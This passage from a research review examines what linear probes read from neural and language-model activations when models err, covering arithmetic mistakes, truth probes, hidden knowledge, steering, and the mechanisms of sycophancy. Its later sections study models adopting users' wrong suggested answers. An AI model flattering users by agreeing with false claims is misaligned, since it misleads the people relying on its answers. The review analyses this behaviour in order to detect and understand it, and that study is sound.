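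In a mouse study, the reversal came later. In *Parallel processing of working memory and temporal information*, Bae, Jeong and colleagues (2021) presented a water port on the mouse's left or right, withdrew it for four seconds, and then offered both ports. The mouse had to lick the one it had seen before. The researchers trained a decoder on prefrontal activity from correct trials to predict which port the mouse had seen, then tested it on error trials. The decoder's accuracy fell gradually to chance during the delay, and below chance once the delay had ended.

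Bae and colleagues conclude that the mice registered the port but did not maintain the memory well. Scores fell below chance when the mice were choosing the wrong port, so their brain activity at that point resembled the activity on correct trials for that port. Unlike the monkey result, that resemblance could reflect the lick itself as much as a decision.

Errors were scarce, averaging about five per session for the left port and seven for the right, so the researchers had to pool neurons from different sessions. They repeated the experiment with a method that recorded many neurons at once, in sessions with 13 to 46 errors. The signal again deteriorated on error trials, with delays of up to 25 seconds.

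### Why a score at chance is ambiguous

If a decoder falls to chance on errors, the animal may have lost the information, or it may never have encoded the stimulus properly. Chillale, Shamma and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamics and maintenance of categorical responses in primary auditory cortex*, tried to determine where errors began. Two ferrets heard trains of clicks at six rates, waited for a second, and then had to lick only if the rate was on the correct side of 14 clicks per second. The researchers considered three explanations for the errors:

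- The ferret encoded the sound well but put it in the wrong category.
- The ferret categorised the sound correctly but lost the category during the delay.
- The ferret encoded the sound poorly from the start.

If the first explanation is right, activity on false alarms should look like activity on hits, and activity on misses should look like activity on correct rejections. A decoder trained on correct trials should then score below chance on error trials. Its accuracy on those trials dropped during the sound, was at chance during the delay, and went below chance only in the response window, when the ferrets reported their choices. Chillale and colleagues concluded that most errors probably came from poor encoding of the sound.

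This has some direct support, since a separate measure of the sensory response was weaker on errors in both ferrets, but a measure of the category signal during the sound was significantly weaker in only one. Difficulty may also contribute. The ferrets were prone to lick wrongly for sounds close to the boundary, and a decoder might do worse on those sounds even if the brain encoded every rate equally well.

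*Coexistence of state, choice, and sensory integration coding in barrel cortex LII/III* (2024), however, reports no detectable difference in sensory coding between behavioural outcomes in barrel cortex, which processes touch from the whiskers. The researchers concluded that the animals' perceptual errors did not come from a failure to encode the stimulus.

A chance score in one region is also weak evidence about the rest of the brain. Loggia, Feibes and colleagues (2025), in *The representation of object concepts across the brain*, scanned two monkeys that had learned which colours went with which shapes. The monkeys saw a colour or a shape and then chose its partner from four options. The researchers used only scans from before the options appeared. On error trials, they could use activity in visual cortex to decode what the monkey had seen, but the upcoming wrong choice was easiest to decode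 from prefrontal cortex. A probe study that checks a single layer or token could miss a model's wrong choice in the same way.

One way to make progress is to train the decoder on error trials as well as correct ones. Town, Wood and Bizley (2018), in *Sound identity is represented robustly in auditory cortex during perceptual constancy*, recorded from ferrets that went left or right depending on which of two vowels they heard. Decoding of the vowel was worse on errors, which they recognised could reflect either a poor representation of the sound or a signal about the ferret's choice. They therefore selected equal numbers of correct and error trials, balanced the vowels and responses, and decoded each variable separately. Of 263 recording units (single neurons or small groups), 35.7% carried information about the vowel, 22.1% about the choice and 20.9% about whether the ferret would be right.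 Information about the choice peaked about 100 milliseconds later than information about the vowel.

A nonlinear decoder could use the accuracy signal to predict the ferret's choice by taking the correct answer and reversing it when an error looks likely. A probe on a language model could use the same shortcut. Town and colleagues suggest that the signal might reflect attention, confidence or the expectation of a reward, but their data don't show which.

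### Recurrent networks and grammatical number

By 2018, researchers were comparing classifiers' results on a language network's right and wrong answers. The networks were recurrent, meaning they read a sentence one word at a time and carried an internal state forward. *Under the Hood* (Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues, 2018) studied whether a network kept track of the subject's number, singular or plural, until it reached the verb. In "The label on the bottles is torn", the verb has to agree with "label", but "bottles" is closer to the verb. Linguists call a noun like "bottles" an attractor. The network made an error if it gave a higher probability to "are" than to "is".

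The researchers trained linear classifiers to predict from the network's internal activations whether the correct verb was singular or plural. They tested the classifiers separately on sentences where the network gave the higher probability to the right verb and sentences where it gave it to the wrong one. In the upper of the network's two layers, average accuracy was 90% on the first group and 62% on the second, with chance at 50% for both.

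The average accuracy on the errors doesn't show how accuracy changed over the course of the sentence. To find out when the number information went wrong, Giulianelli and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each word position and tested it at every position. They credit cognitive neuroscience with inspiring this grid of tests, but not the comparison between sentences the network got right and wrong. In their test sentences, the attractor came three words after the subject, and the verb came three words after the attractor. Accuracy was already lower on the errors at the subject and the following word, before the attractor appeared. After the attractor, accuracy fell below chance on the errors but dipped only slightly on the sentences the network got right.

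Giulianelli and colleagues write that the network's states "contain no information anymore" at that point, but with only two possible answers, a score reliably below chance is evidence that the states contain information favoring the wrong one. The classifiers were probably detecting the attractor's number. When the network errs on such sentences, the verb it chooses always has that same number, so the test can't show whether the network had already settled on a verb or had only stored the attractor's number.

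They also tested whether the network used the information the classifiers read. Just after the subject, they changed the network's activations slightly to move the classifiers' predictions towards the correct number, then let the network read on. Its accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on a standard set of difficult sentences, and from 70.7% to 75.6% on nonsense versions of them. The standard set has only 41 sentences, so the first increase amounts to about three more correct answers. The second is better evidence because it amounts to about 18 more out of 369.

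The effect persisted as the network processed later words, which supports the conclusion that early errors in storing the subject's number contribute to wrong verbs. But the method requires knowing the correct number in advance, and most of the network's errors remained. The result shows that the network uses a signal for grammatical number, but it doesn't establish that the classifiers were reading the network's final choice of verb.

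Ravfogel, Tyers and Goldberg (2018), in *Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?*, made a similar comparison in Basque, where noun endings mark both number and grammatical role. Their network had to restore missing endings. For sentences with the verb "da" ("is"), a linear classifier that judged whether a word was grammatically linked to the nearest verb was right 70.2% of the time when the network chose the correct ending and 56.2% when it didn't. Always giving the more common answer would have scored 62.4% overall. The 56.2% is above the 50% expected from random guessing but below this baseline, and interpreting it properly requires the baseline for the errors alone.

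In another test, Ravfogel and colleagues trained a new classifier only on words whose endings the network got wrong, and it recovered the correct number 74.7% of the time. They took this as a sign that the network still encoded much of the necessary information. But a wrong ending can still have the right number, as when the network confuses two singular endings, so the classifier could have got some of that 74.7% by reading the network's own answer.

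### Above, at and below chance

These studies support a rule for interpreting a decoder that has learned to predict the correct answer. When there are two options, the decoder's score on error trials can mean one of three things.

| Score against the correct answer, on errors | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Above chance | The activity still carries information about the correct answer, although the output is wrong |
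| At chance | The information may be missing, or signals for the correct and wrong answers may cancel out |
| Below chance | The activity follows the wrong output, or something that goes with it, such as an attractor |

A decoder's accuracy is an average over trials, so opposite signals can cancel out. If the decoder's output matches the stimulus on half of the errors and the choice on the other half, its accuracy is 50%, even if every trial contains a clear signal. In *Encoding of Spatial Attention by Primate Prefrontal Cortex Neuronal Ensembles* (2018), a decoder identified where a monkey was supposed to be attending with 87.4% accuracy on correct trials, but only 50.7% on errors. On the errors where the monkey responded to a distractor, accuracy was 47.1%. It should have been about 13% if the monkey had attended to the distractor every time and the decoder had worked as well as on correct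 trials. The monkey may have attended to the distractor on some of these trials and to the target on others, or it may have attended to neither.

A score above or below chance can also combine different results from different errors. An accuracy of 60% could come from weak information about the correct answer on every error, or from information about the correct answer on 60% of errors and about the wrong choice on the other 40%. When there are more than two options, a score below chance shows only that the decoder tends to avoid the correct answer. Researchers have to decode the wrong choice directly, as Loggia and colleagues did, to find out whether the activity contains information about that choice.

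## The model's own mistakes

Arithmetic is convenient for testing what a probe reads when a language model is wrong, because researchers can generate any number of sums and grade the answers automatically. In the addition study described earlier, Sun and colleagues had Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, add pairs of three-digit numbers with totals below 1,000. Some of their probes read the first digit of the total the model was about to write, and others read the first digit of the correct total.

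### Two digits in one hidden state

The model got 3,329 of these 319,972 sums wrong, about 1%, and all but one of those mistakes affected the first digit, the hundreds. That digit is therefore a good stand-in for the whole answer. It is also the next thing the model writes, because Gemma writes numbers one digit at a time.

A random test set would contain too few errors to be useful, so Sun and colleagues picked 800 sums, with roughly equal numbers of right and wrong answers and of each first digit from 2 to 9. They trained new probes at each of the model's 26 layers on 560 of the sums and tested them on the other 240. One of their designs, a circular probe, uses two sets of weights to turn the hidden state into a point on a plane. It then measures the point's angle θ around the origin and predicts the digit 10θ/2π, so the ten digits are evenly spaced around a circle.

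In the last few layers, the circular probe, a logistic probe and a small neural network all predicted the model's digit with about 92% accuracy. When the researchers trained the same types of probe to predict the correct digit instead, accuracy was over 90%. A probe that placed the digits along a straight line failed at both tasks.

Half of the answers were wrong, so by the lower-bound formula, the output probe must have predicted the model's wrong digit on at least (0.92 − 0.5)/0.5 = 84% of the errors. The same calculation gives at least 80% for the correct-digit probe. The two probes therefore failed on at most 16% and 20% of the errors, so both succeeded on at least 64%. This means that for most errors, the probes recovered both the wrong digit and the correct one from the same hidden state. The test set had only about 120 errors, so each of these percentages could be off by several points.

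The last layer's hidden state determines the model's scores for the next token, so an ideal output probe would be right almost every time. The actual probe is right only 92% of the time, probably because its training set is small. Compared with that 92%, over 90% for the correct digit is very good.

### Whether the probe does the addition

Both numbers were readable at layer 5, long before the correct total was, which is the main evidence that the probes weren't adding the numbers themselves.

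The circular probe strengthens the case because it did about as well as the neural network, even though it reads only a single angle and so has little capacity to add.

The small training set makes the layer-5 result harder to interpret. A probe trained on only 560 examples may have been unable to learn addition at layer 5, and later layers may make addition easier to learn. A useful control would be to train the same probes, at the same late layers, to predict something the model has no reason to calculate, such as the first digit of the difference between the two numbers. If the probes could predict that equally well, they would probably be doing the arithmetic themselves.

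### Using the probes to catch errors

The detectors described earlier flag an error when the two probes disagree. Sun and colleagues also trained a pair of circular probes jointly, and trained a single neural network to predict directly whether the model's first digit would be right. The best detectors approached 95% accuracy.

The later experiments used the single network, which performed best. That network never has to identify either digit. It could detect errors by detecting that the model is uncertain, so its success isn't enough to show that the hidden state contains the correct answer.

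The detectors would also be less useful on ordinary sums than these figures suggest. Suppose a detector is right 95% of the time on both correct and incorrect answers. In 10,000 ordinary sums, with about 104 errors, it would flag 99 of the errors and 495 correct answers, so five out of six flags would be false alarms.

The researchers then used word problems that require only addition. When the model wrote each step as an equation, detectors trained on plain sums were still about 85% accurate. When it reasoned in ordinary prose, the best probe for the model's digit scored 87%, but the best probe for the correct digit scored only 69%. Half of the answers in that test were wrong, so a probe with a score of 69% could have matched the correct digit on as few as 38% of the errors. The strong result for plain sums may therefore depend on their fixed format.

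### When the answer is in the prompt

The task in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* is simpler than the sums because the model only has to repeat a word from the prompt. The prompt might assign "apple" to KEY1 and "banana" to KEY2, with filler after each, and then ask for KEY1. The filler repeats the wrong word 12 times. The paper calls a wrong answer here a procedural hallucination because the model has the information it needs but fails to follow the procedure.

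With 256 filler tokens in each stretch, Qwen2.5-3B gave the right word in only 20% of trials. When its wrong answer was another word from a list of about 50 candidates, a linear probe on the last layer recovered the correct word 73.9% of the time, against 2% by chance. The paper's main text describes a probe trained on errors, but in its detailed protocol the researchers train the probe on half of all the trials and score it on errors from the other half.

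This was the best of four results. In the second task below, the prompt gives one key three values in turn and asks for the first. The last column shows the score a probe would get by picking at random among the words the prompt had assigned.

| Task | Filler tokens | Model's accuracy | Probe's accuracy on errors | Random pick from assigned words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two keys | 256 | 20.0% | 73.9% | 50% |
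| Two keys | 512 | 0% | 39.0% | 50% |
| One key, three values | 256 | 6.9% | 35.4% | 33% |
| One key, three values | 512 | 0% | 12.4% | 33% |

All four scores are far above 2%, so the hidden state carries information about the words in the prompt. But only the first is clearly better than a random pick from the assigned words, and even that score could come from a shortcut. Since the model was wrong on 80% of those trials, a probe could do well by finding the assigned word that the model was not about to write.

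The paper does show that the model can answer correctly when the information is closer. Restating the assignment every 128 tokens raised Qwen's score on the two-key task from 0 to 399 out of 400, even with 1,024 filler tokens.

### Errors made with confidence

A probe that only repeats a model's confidence adds nothing, because the output already shows it. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, checked for this using 15 models with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. They asked each model whether each of a series of claims was true and recorded the probability it gave to "Yes". They kept the half of the claims where this probability was furthest from 50%.

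On that confident half, they measured how well the model's own probability and a probe's reading of the last layer each separated true claims from false ones. The table shows how much higher the probe's AUROC was, using the median across models. The logistic probe is an ordinary linear probe, while the mass-mean probe uses the direction from the average hidden state for false claims to the average for true ones.

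| Dataset | Confident answers that were wrong | Gain, mass-mean probe | Gain, logistic probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 39% | +0.18 | +0.30 |
| RTE (whether one text implies another) | 26% | +0.05 | +0.02 |
| IMDB (sentiment of film reviews) | 18% | +0.01 | +0.07 |
| BoolQ (questions about a passage) | 17% | +0.02 | +0.12 |
| Geometry of Truth (simple facts) | 12% | +0.03 | +0.13 |

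On TruthfulQA, both probes beat the output for every model. Gorbett and colleagues conclude that probes are worth using where a model is often confident and wrong, since elsewhere its confidence is already a good guide. This explains the TruthfulQA result but not all the results in the table. Models were confidently wrong more often on RTE than on Geometry of Truth, yet the logistic probe's gain over the output was much smaller on RTE.

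The way the researchers asked the questions may explain some of the gains. On the simple facts, which include statements such as "Fifty-one is larger than fifty-two", the logistic probe gained 0.36 for Qwen3-27B but only 0.02 for the 405-billion-parameter Llama. A model of Qwen's size should be able to compare two numbers easily, but the researchers presented the claims without the chat formatting such models normally receive and with reasoning switched off. For some models, the low score may therefore reflect a poor method of getting answers.

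The confident half also includes many correct answers. A higher AUROC there shows that the probe has some information the output lacks, but it doesn't show how often the probe is right when the model is wrong.

### Does the model know the answer?

Some researchers describe results like these as knowledge that the model has but doesn't express. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained probes to judge whether an answer the model had written was correct. The probes worked best when they read the hidden state at the answer itself, such as the word "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. For one Mistral model on trivia questions, the AUROC was 0.85 at the answer and 0.76 at the end of the question. Orgad and colleagues also found that such probes could distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question, and concluded that a model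 may encode the correct answer and still consistently give a wrong one.

Their probe evaluates an answer that is already in the text. It can indicate whether "Hartford" or another city looks right, but it can't produce the name of the capital. Their probes also failed to transfer between tasks that need different skills, which is evidence against a single truth signal shared by all tasks.

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, turned the idea of unexpressed knowledge into something measurable. They start with a list of right and wrong answers to a question, and a method that gives each answer a score. The model's knowledge of the fact, according to that method, is

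K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher than the wrong one) / (all pairs of a right and a wrong answer)

K is essentially an AUROC calculated within one question. A model has hidden knowledge if some method that uses its internal activations gives a clearly higher average K than every method that uses only its output probabilities.

Gekhman and colleagues tested three models on about 1,700 questions about people's spouses, products' manufacturers, musicians' record labels and books' authors, sampling 1,000 answers to each question. They compared a linear probe with three output-based scores: the probability of the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model would call the answer true. K was higher for the probe in all three models, by 40% on average, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

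For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 of the model's answers were wrong, so the researchers added the right one to the list. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it. Because that answer never appeared in 1,000 samples, the model's chance of giving it was probably below 0.4%.

This is good evidence that the activations contain information that the output probabilities don't reveal, but it tests recognition rather than recall. The probe reads the hidden state after the researchers have supplied the answer, and a student may likewise recognise a name they couldn't have recalled. The comparison also favours the probe because it was trained on about 2,000 graded questions of the same four kinds, while the output-based scores had no such training.

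The sums are a stronger case in one way, because nobody shows the model the correct digit before the probe reads it. They are weaker in another, because the accuracy figures don't rule out that the correct digit was often the model's second choice. If it was, the model's output probabilities would have revealed it too.

Before either of these studies, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, had argued that probes can beat outputs for more ordinary reasons. They tested GPT2-XL and GPT-J, which are very old models by current standards, on three sets of two-option questions. They defined three kinds of disagreement:

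- Confabulation: the output is confident and wrong, and the probe is unsure.
- Heterogeneity: the output and the probe do well on different questions.
- "Deception": the output is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right. They took the word from earlier papers and don't claim that the model intends to mislead.

Most of the disagreements were of the first two kinds. On BoolQ and SciQ, the output was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse. The third dataset, CREAK, had many cases of "deception", but the probe also made many errors there. The models' outputs were right on only 50% to 51% of CREAK questions, about chance, and Liu and colleagues think a better prompt would probably have changed the results.

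They also tested how much training on the task matters by training GPT2-XL itself on question-and-answer pairs. The trained model's outputs beat the probe on the original model by 6.9 percentage points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, but the probe remained 1.7 points ahead on BoolQ. Much of a probe's advantage can therefore come from its training on labelled examples.

Liu and colleagues attribute much of the probes' success to better calibration, meaning that a probe's confidence matches how often it is right. Calibration alone can't explain the later result from Gekhman and colleagues, because K depends only on the order of the answers to a question, not on how confident the scores are. The training advantage could explain some of that result. Together, the studies support the view that hidden states often contain information that favours the correct answer, and that a trained probe can extract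 it better than the model's own output does. Whether this information counts as knowledge depends partly on whether the model can use it.

### Does the model use what the probe reads?

Sun and colleagues' detector flagged 200 steps in the word problems, of which 178 were real errors. They told the model that the flagged step looked suspicious and had it redo the calculation. With the most successful wordings, the model corrected 21 of the 178 errors (11.8%) and left all 22 correct steps unchanged. If the correct total was available to the model, the model rarely used it, although the wrong total was still in the text and may have influenced the second attempt.

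A more direct test is to change the activations. Tiwari and colleagues did this with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few directions, or features, from a long list. Theirs had 16,384 features. If feature i has direction dᵢ and strength fᵢ, a probe with weights w gives the score

w·h ≈ Σ fᵢ(w·dᵢ)

The size of w·dᵢ shows how strongly the probe responds to a feature. To find out which features affect the model's answer, the researchers measured how much a small change in each feature would shift the model's output between "True" and "False".

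As described earlier, few features ranked highly on both measures. Deleting those few changed many more answers than deleting the features that ranked highly only for the probe, but it shifted the probe's reading less, by 5% compared with 24%. We would expect this if many of the features the probe relies on have little effect on the output.

The contrast was weaker when they chose the features on one half of the data and deleted them on the other. Deleting shared features then changed 12.2% of the answers and deleting probe-only features changed 8.5%, compared with 1.0% for random features. Removing the probe's whole direction changed 18.1%, so the direction does affect the model's answers.

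None of this made the model more accurate. In one test on 800 statements, deleting 16 shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The deletions pushed the model towards "False" whether or not that was correct. The researchers had also instructed the model, Gemma-2-9B, to answer wrongly, so its errors were mostly not mistakes in the usual sense. A model following such an instruction may well use information about the truth differently from a model making an honest mistake.

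*Attention Deficits in Language Models* used patching to study real mistakes. The researchers copied activations from runs with harmless filler into runs in which the filler repeated the wrong word. In three models, copying late attention outputs tended to favour the correct word, while copying late MLP outputs tended to favour the wrong one. This helps locate where the answer goes wrong. But the researchers copied whole layer outputs rather than the probe's direction, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model uses the signal the probe reads.

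Liu (2026), who is not the Liu of the 2023 study, tried to use steering to correct real mistakes that Llama-3.1-8B made on medical exam questions. The paper, *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, focuses on mistakes on questions that the model answered correctly in at least six of ten attempts. Liu calls these mistakes overthinking.

A probe distinguished overthinking from other mistakes with 71.6% accuracy, while always guessing the more common class would have scored 66.7%. The abstract calls the 71.6% balanced accuracy, which averages the scores for the two classes, but the main text gives the balanced figure as 62.3%. The probe caught only 34% of the overthinking cases. A second probe, which distinguished overthinking from correct answers, scored 81.5%.

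Liu then tried 29 ways of adding fixed directions to the model's activations as it answered 1,273 test questions. None reliably improved accuracy. Steering with the direction for each type of mistake changed accuracy by −0.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −2.8 to +2.4. Steering with the direction common to all types reduced it by 12.1 points. Deleting the overthinking direction lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while deleting random directions had almost no effect on average, so correct answers seem to depend on something in that direction. A small neural network trained to edit the activations did somewhat better, correcting 140 wrong answers and making 104 correct answers wrong, a gain of 2.8 points.

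The failure of steering is less surprising because these probes detected that an answer was wrong, or wrong in a certain way, and a direction for "wrong" doesn't indicate which of the other options is right. The probes also read the hidden state at the end of the response, after the model had given its answer. At the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, a probe for overthinking scored 54.4%, against 50% for chance. Most of the signal therefore didn't exist yet when the model began to answer, and the failure is weak evidence about whether a model ignores a correct answer that it already holds.

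The sums would allow a better test, because the probe there identifies a specific correct digit before the model writes anything. For sums the model gets wrong, researchers could rotate the hidden state towards the correct digit within the plane that the circular probe reads. If the model then wrote that digit, and equally large rotations towards other digits made it write those instead, the model would be using the signal the probe reads. If the probe's prediction changed but the model's digit stayed the same, the probe would probably be reading information that the model doesn't use at that point. Sun and colleagues left the activations unchanged, so their results show that a probe can read the correct digit, but not whether that information affects what the model writes.

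## Wrong answers suggested by the user

Mistakes like Gemma's wrong sums are rare on questions a model can answer, so researchers have to search for them. Researchers can produce more by having a user suggest a wrong answer, and they then know in advance which wrong answer to look for. But the suggestion also puts that answer in the prompt, where a probe can read it without detecting anything about the model's choice.

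### Agreement, resistance and other errors

When the prompt contains a user's claim, c, the model's answer falls into one of four groups. The examples use the earlier question about Python functions, whose correct answer is (2).

| Group | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine agreement | y = c = y\* | User suggests (2), model gives (2) |
| Sycophantic agreement | y = c ≠ y\* | User suggests (3), model gives (3) |
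| Resistance | y = y\* ≠ c | User suggests (3), model gives (2) |
| Other errors | y ≠ y\* and y ≠ c | User suggests (3), model gives (4) |

The other errors include cases where the user is right and the model disagrees. If the user makes a wrong claim about a yes-or-no question, the model can only agree or disagree.

Now imagine three probes, each of which reads one thing perfectly. The table shows how often each would match the model's output.

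| What the probe reads | Genuine agreement | Sycophantic agreement | Resistance | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's output | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| The correct answer | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| The user's claim | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

When a model adopts a wrong answer suggested by the user, a probe that reads the correct answer never matches the model's answer, so the test can identify it. But a probe that reads the user's suggestion from the prompt would match every time, so these cases can't distinguish it from a probe that reads the model's own answer.

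Resistant answers distinguish the model's output from the user's claim. If the user suggests (3) and the model answers (2), a probe that reads the output predicts (2) and a probe that reads the claim predicts (3). But resistant answers can't distinguish the output from the correct answer, so a study also needs answers in which the model adopts the user's suggestion. It should score the two groups separately, because on an equal mix, a probe that reads the correct answer and one that reads the claim would both match the output 50% of the time.

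As with y and y\*, a probe trained only on cases where y and c are the same could learn either one.

Even with both groups, a probe could find the two candidate answers and use the user's tone to guess which one the model will choose. A model may accept a wrong answer more often from a confident professor than from someone who sounds unsure. Using the same wording in both groups removes this clue.

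### Checking what the model answers by itself

A model that repeats a user's wrong claim might have made the same mistake anyway. *THESIS-MoE* (2026) therefore defines sycophancy as a change of answer caused by the user's stated belief, rather than as agreement. To check for this, researchers also ask each question with a neutral prompt, which contains no suggestion, and keep only the questions the model then answers correctly.

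Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) used a strict version of this filter in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*. The correct answer had to be at least 2.7 times as likely as the runner-up (a difference of 1 in log-probability) and appear in at least 40 of 50 sampled replies.

The filter selects questions on which the model is confident, and wrong suggestions are least likely to change the model's answers to those questions. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel et al., 2026) reports a sycophancy rate of only 8.5% for Llama-3.3-70B on science and mathematics questions, even though the users in the prompts claimed to be experts. The rate was lower when the model's original answer was right, and it fell as the model's confidence rose. At 8.5%, collecting 150 sycophantic answers takes about 1,800 questions.

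Vennemeyer and colleagues' filtered questions were easier, and their model almost never agreed with a false claim. On a harder, unfiltered set about common misconceptions, 49.8% of its outputs agreed with the user's misinformation. The model might have made some of those mistakes without the user, so relaxing the filter provides more cases but makes them harder to interpret.

Filtering also makes the correct answer the same as the model's own original answer. If a probe recovers y\* while the model is repeating the user's wrong claim, the probe may be reading the answer the model would have given without that claim. A test on filtered questions cannot distinguish this from reading the correct answer.

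### How a suggestion reaches the answer

*Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studies where in the model a user's suggestion changes the answer. It uses three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and four-option questions from science, medicine and engineering. Results below are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct unless stated otherwise.

They ran each question in three versions:

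- The plain prompt contains no suggestion.
- The deceptive prompt adds a wrong suggestion, such as "I believe the answer is (B)".
- The label-swapped prompt contains no suggestion but exchanges the letters of the correct option and a wrong one.

Suppose the correct answer is helium, option (D), and option (B) is hydrogen. Under the deceptive prompt, the model changes its answer from (D) to (B) because the user suggests (B). Under the label-swapped prompt, it also changes from (D) to (B), but only because helium now has the letter B. Comparing the two changes can separate the effect of the suggestion from the ordinary process of choosing a letter. All three prompts end with the start of a reply, "I believe the answer is (", so the model's next token is its answer.

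The researchers kept only questions that the model answered correctly and for which it still chose the correct text when they swapped letters or option texts. They then tried each wrong option as the user's suggestion and kept the question if at least one made the model prefer the suggested answer. If several did, they used the one with the strongest effect.

#### Patching one layer at a time

To find out when the suggestion takes effect, Chen and colleagues copied the last token's hidden state from the plain run into one of the other runs, one layer at a time. They measured the result using logits, the scores a model gives to possible next tokens before it converts them into probabilities. Let D be the logit of the plain run's letter minus the logit of the letter the model switches to. The recovery from a patch is

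(D_patched − D_target) / (D_plain − D_target)

where the target is the deceptive or label-swapped run. A recovery of 0 means that the patch had no effect, and 1 means that it fully restored the original preference.

In the label-swapped run, recovery stayed near 0 up to layer 16 and jumped at layer 17. The logit lens also showed no clear answer before layer 17. In the deceptive run, recovery began to rise at about layer 12. The last token's hidden state therefore contains something that pushes the model towards the user's answer several layers before the model selects an answer letter. A probe trained on those layers could predict sycophantic answers by reading only the user's suggestion.

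#### Early heads and late heads

Each attention layer consists of several heads that work separately. This Llama model has 1,024 heads in total. Chen and colleagues patched them one at a time and found two groups that affected the answer.

Some heads before layer 17 had an effect in the deceptive run but not in the label-swapped run. Across all the early heads, the correlation between their effects in the two runs was only 0.26. From layer 17 onwards, the heads that mattered in one run usually mattered in the other, and the correlation was 0.85. The researchers call the important early heads opinion heads and the important late ones answer retrieval heads.

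They then trained linear probes on the output of each important head, with separate probes for the correct answer and the user's suggested answer, in both the plain and the deceptive run. They compared the scores with those of probes trained on shuffled labels.

| Heads | Strongly readable in the plain run | Strongly readable in the deceptive run |
|---|---|---|
| Early (opinion) | Neither answer | The user's claim |
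| Late (answer retrieval) | The correct answer | The user's claim |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the late heads carry whichever answer the model gives. The probe results alone don't establish this, because y and c are the same on every question in the deceptive run. The late heads could instead carry the user's claim when there is one and the correct answer when there isn't. The label-swapped run makes this less likely, since the same heads help determine the letter when no user has expressed an opinion.

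Cases where the model answers correctly despite the user's wrong suggestion would test this directly. If the researchers are right, the late heads should carry the correct answer in these cases. The early heads might still carry the user's claim, which would mean that the model had represented the suggestion but overridden it. If the early heads don't carry it, the model may have answered correctly because the suggestion never reached the last token.

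The screening removed cases in which the model resisted the user's wrong suggestion, although these were probably common. At least one wrong suggestion changed the model's answer on 32.8% of the questions that passed the earlier checks. On the other 67.2%, the model preferred the correct answer to every wrong suggestion. Some weaker suggestions may also have failed on the questions that remained, which would provide both resistant and sycophantic answers to the same question.

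#### Removing the suggestion's effect

Replacing the outputs of four early heads with those from the plain run reduced the rate of sycophantic answers from 100% to 13.5%. The rate started at 100% because of the screening, so any disturbance could only have lowered it. A better test is whether the model becomes more accurate under the deceptive prompt without becoming less accurate under the plain one.

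Chen and colleagues tested this by setting heads' outputs to zero, a method called ablation. Removing a single early head raised accuracy under the deceptive prompt by up to 44 percentage points and lowered accuracy under the plain prompt by at most 6. Removing a small set of these heads eliminated most of the sycophantic answers, with little loss of accuracy under the plain prompt. In the other two models, the largest gains from removing one head were 16 and 18 points, because the signal was spread across more heads. This is good evidence that the early heads carry information that causes the model to adopt the user's wrong answer.

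The researchers infer that the early heads mostly carry a pointer to the option the user prefers, rather than the answer itself, and that later layers use this pointer to find the answer. When the user described the wrong option without using its letter or any of its words, eight of the ten most important early heads were the same as before. The researchers also copied heads' outputs between unrelated trivia questions, each with its own wrong suggestion. Copying a late head's output made the other question's wrong answer more likely, but copying an early head's output had only about a fifth of that effect.

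The mechanism changes when the user expresses doubt without naming an answer, as in "Are you sure?". Only four of the ten most important early heads were the same in both settings. Probes could read the original correct answer from several of the heads that mattered only when the user named no answer, even though the model was about to abandon it. Chen and colleagues think these heads suppress the correct answer. If so, a probe could recover y\* from heads that push the output away from it.

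### Genuine and sycophantic agreement

Vennemeyer and colleagues asked whether a model's activations differ between agreement with a true claim and agreement with a false one. In a typical example, the user says "I believe 18−12 = 5" and asks for the model's view, and the reply is either 5 or 6. They varied both the claim and the reply to create examples of genuine agreement, sycophantic agreement, and correct and incorrect disagreement.

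Each kind of agreement had its own mass-mean probe, whose direction ran from the average hidden state of all other examples to the average for that kind. The hidden states came from the end of the reply.

In Qwen3-30B, these directions separated sycophantic from genuine agreement with an AUROC of about 0.6 to 0.8 in layers 5 to 15, and above 0.97 in layers 20 to 30. In the early layers of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the method misclassified only 42 of 20,000 disagreements, but it labelled 42% of sycophantic replies as genuine and 51% of genuine ones as sycophantic. In late layers, those error rates fell to 7% and 6%. The early layers therefore indicate whether the reply matches the claim, and the late layers also indicate whether the claim is true.

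The classifier has access to both the claim and the finished reply, so it isn't predicting what the model will say. The model probably didn't write the sycophantic replies, because it almost never agreed with false claims on these questions, yet the data contained as many sycophantic replies as genuine ones. To separate sycophantic from genuine agreement, a probe only has to detect whether the user's claim is false.

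Results from earlier tokens also suggest that the signal is a judgement about a completed statement. In one layer of the Llama model, the AUROC was 0.97 for arithmetic and 1.00 for factual claims at the final token, but 0.68 and 0.56 two tokens earlier.

Steering provides some evidence that the sycophancy direction represents something more specific than falsehood. Adding it to Qwen3-30B raised the rate of sycophantic agreement by an average of 16.6 percentage points across layers, while the largest side effect, on either genuine agreement or flattery, averaged 1.0 point. If the direction represented only falsehood, adding it would probably have made the model reject true claims as well. The effect was much weaker on the unfiltered questions about misconceptions, where strong steering moved the rate from a baseline of 49.8% to 45.3% in one direction and 52.7% in the other.

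### Truth probes on sycophantic answers

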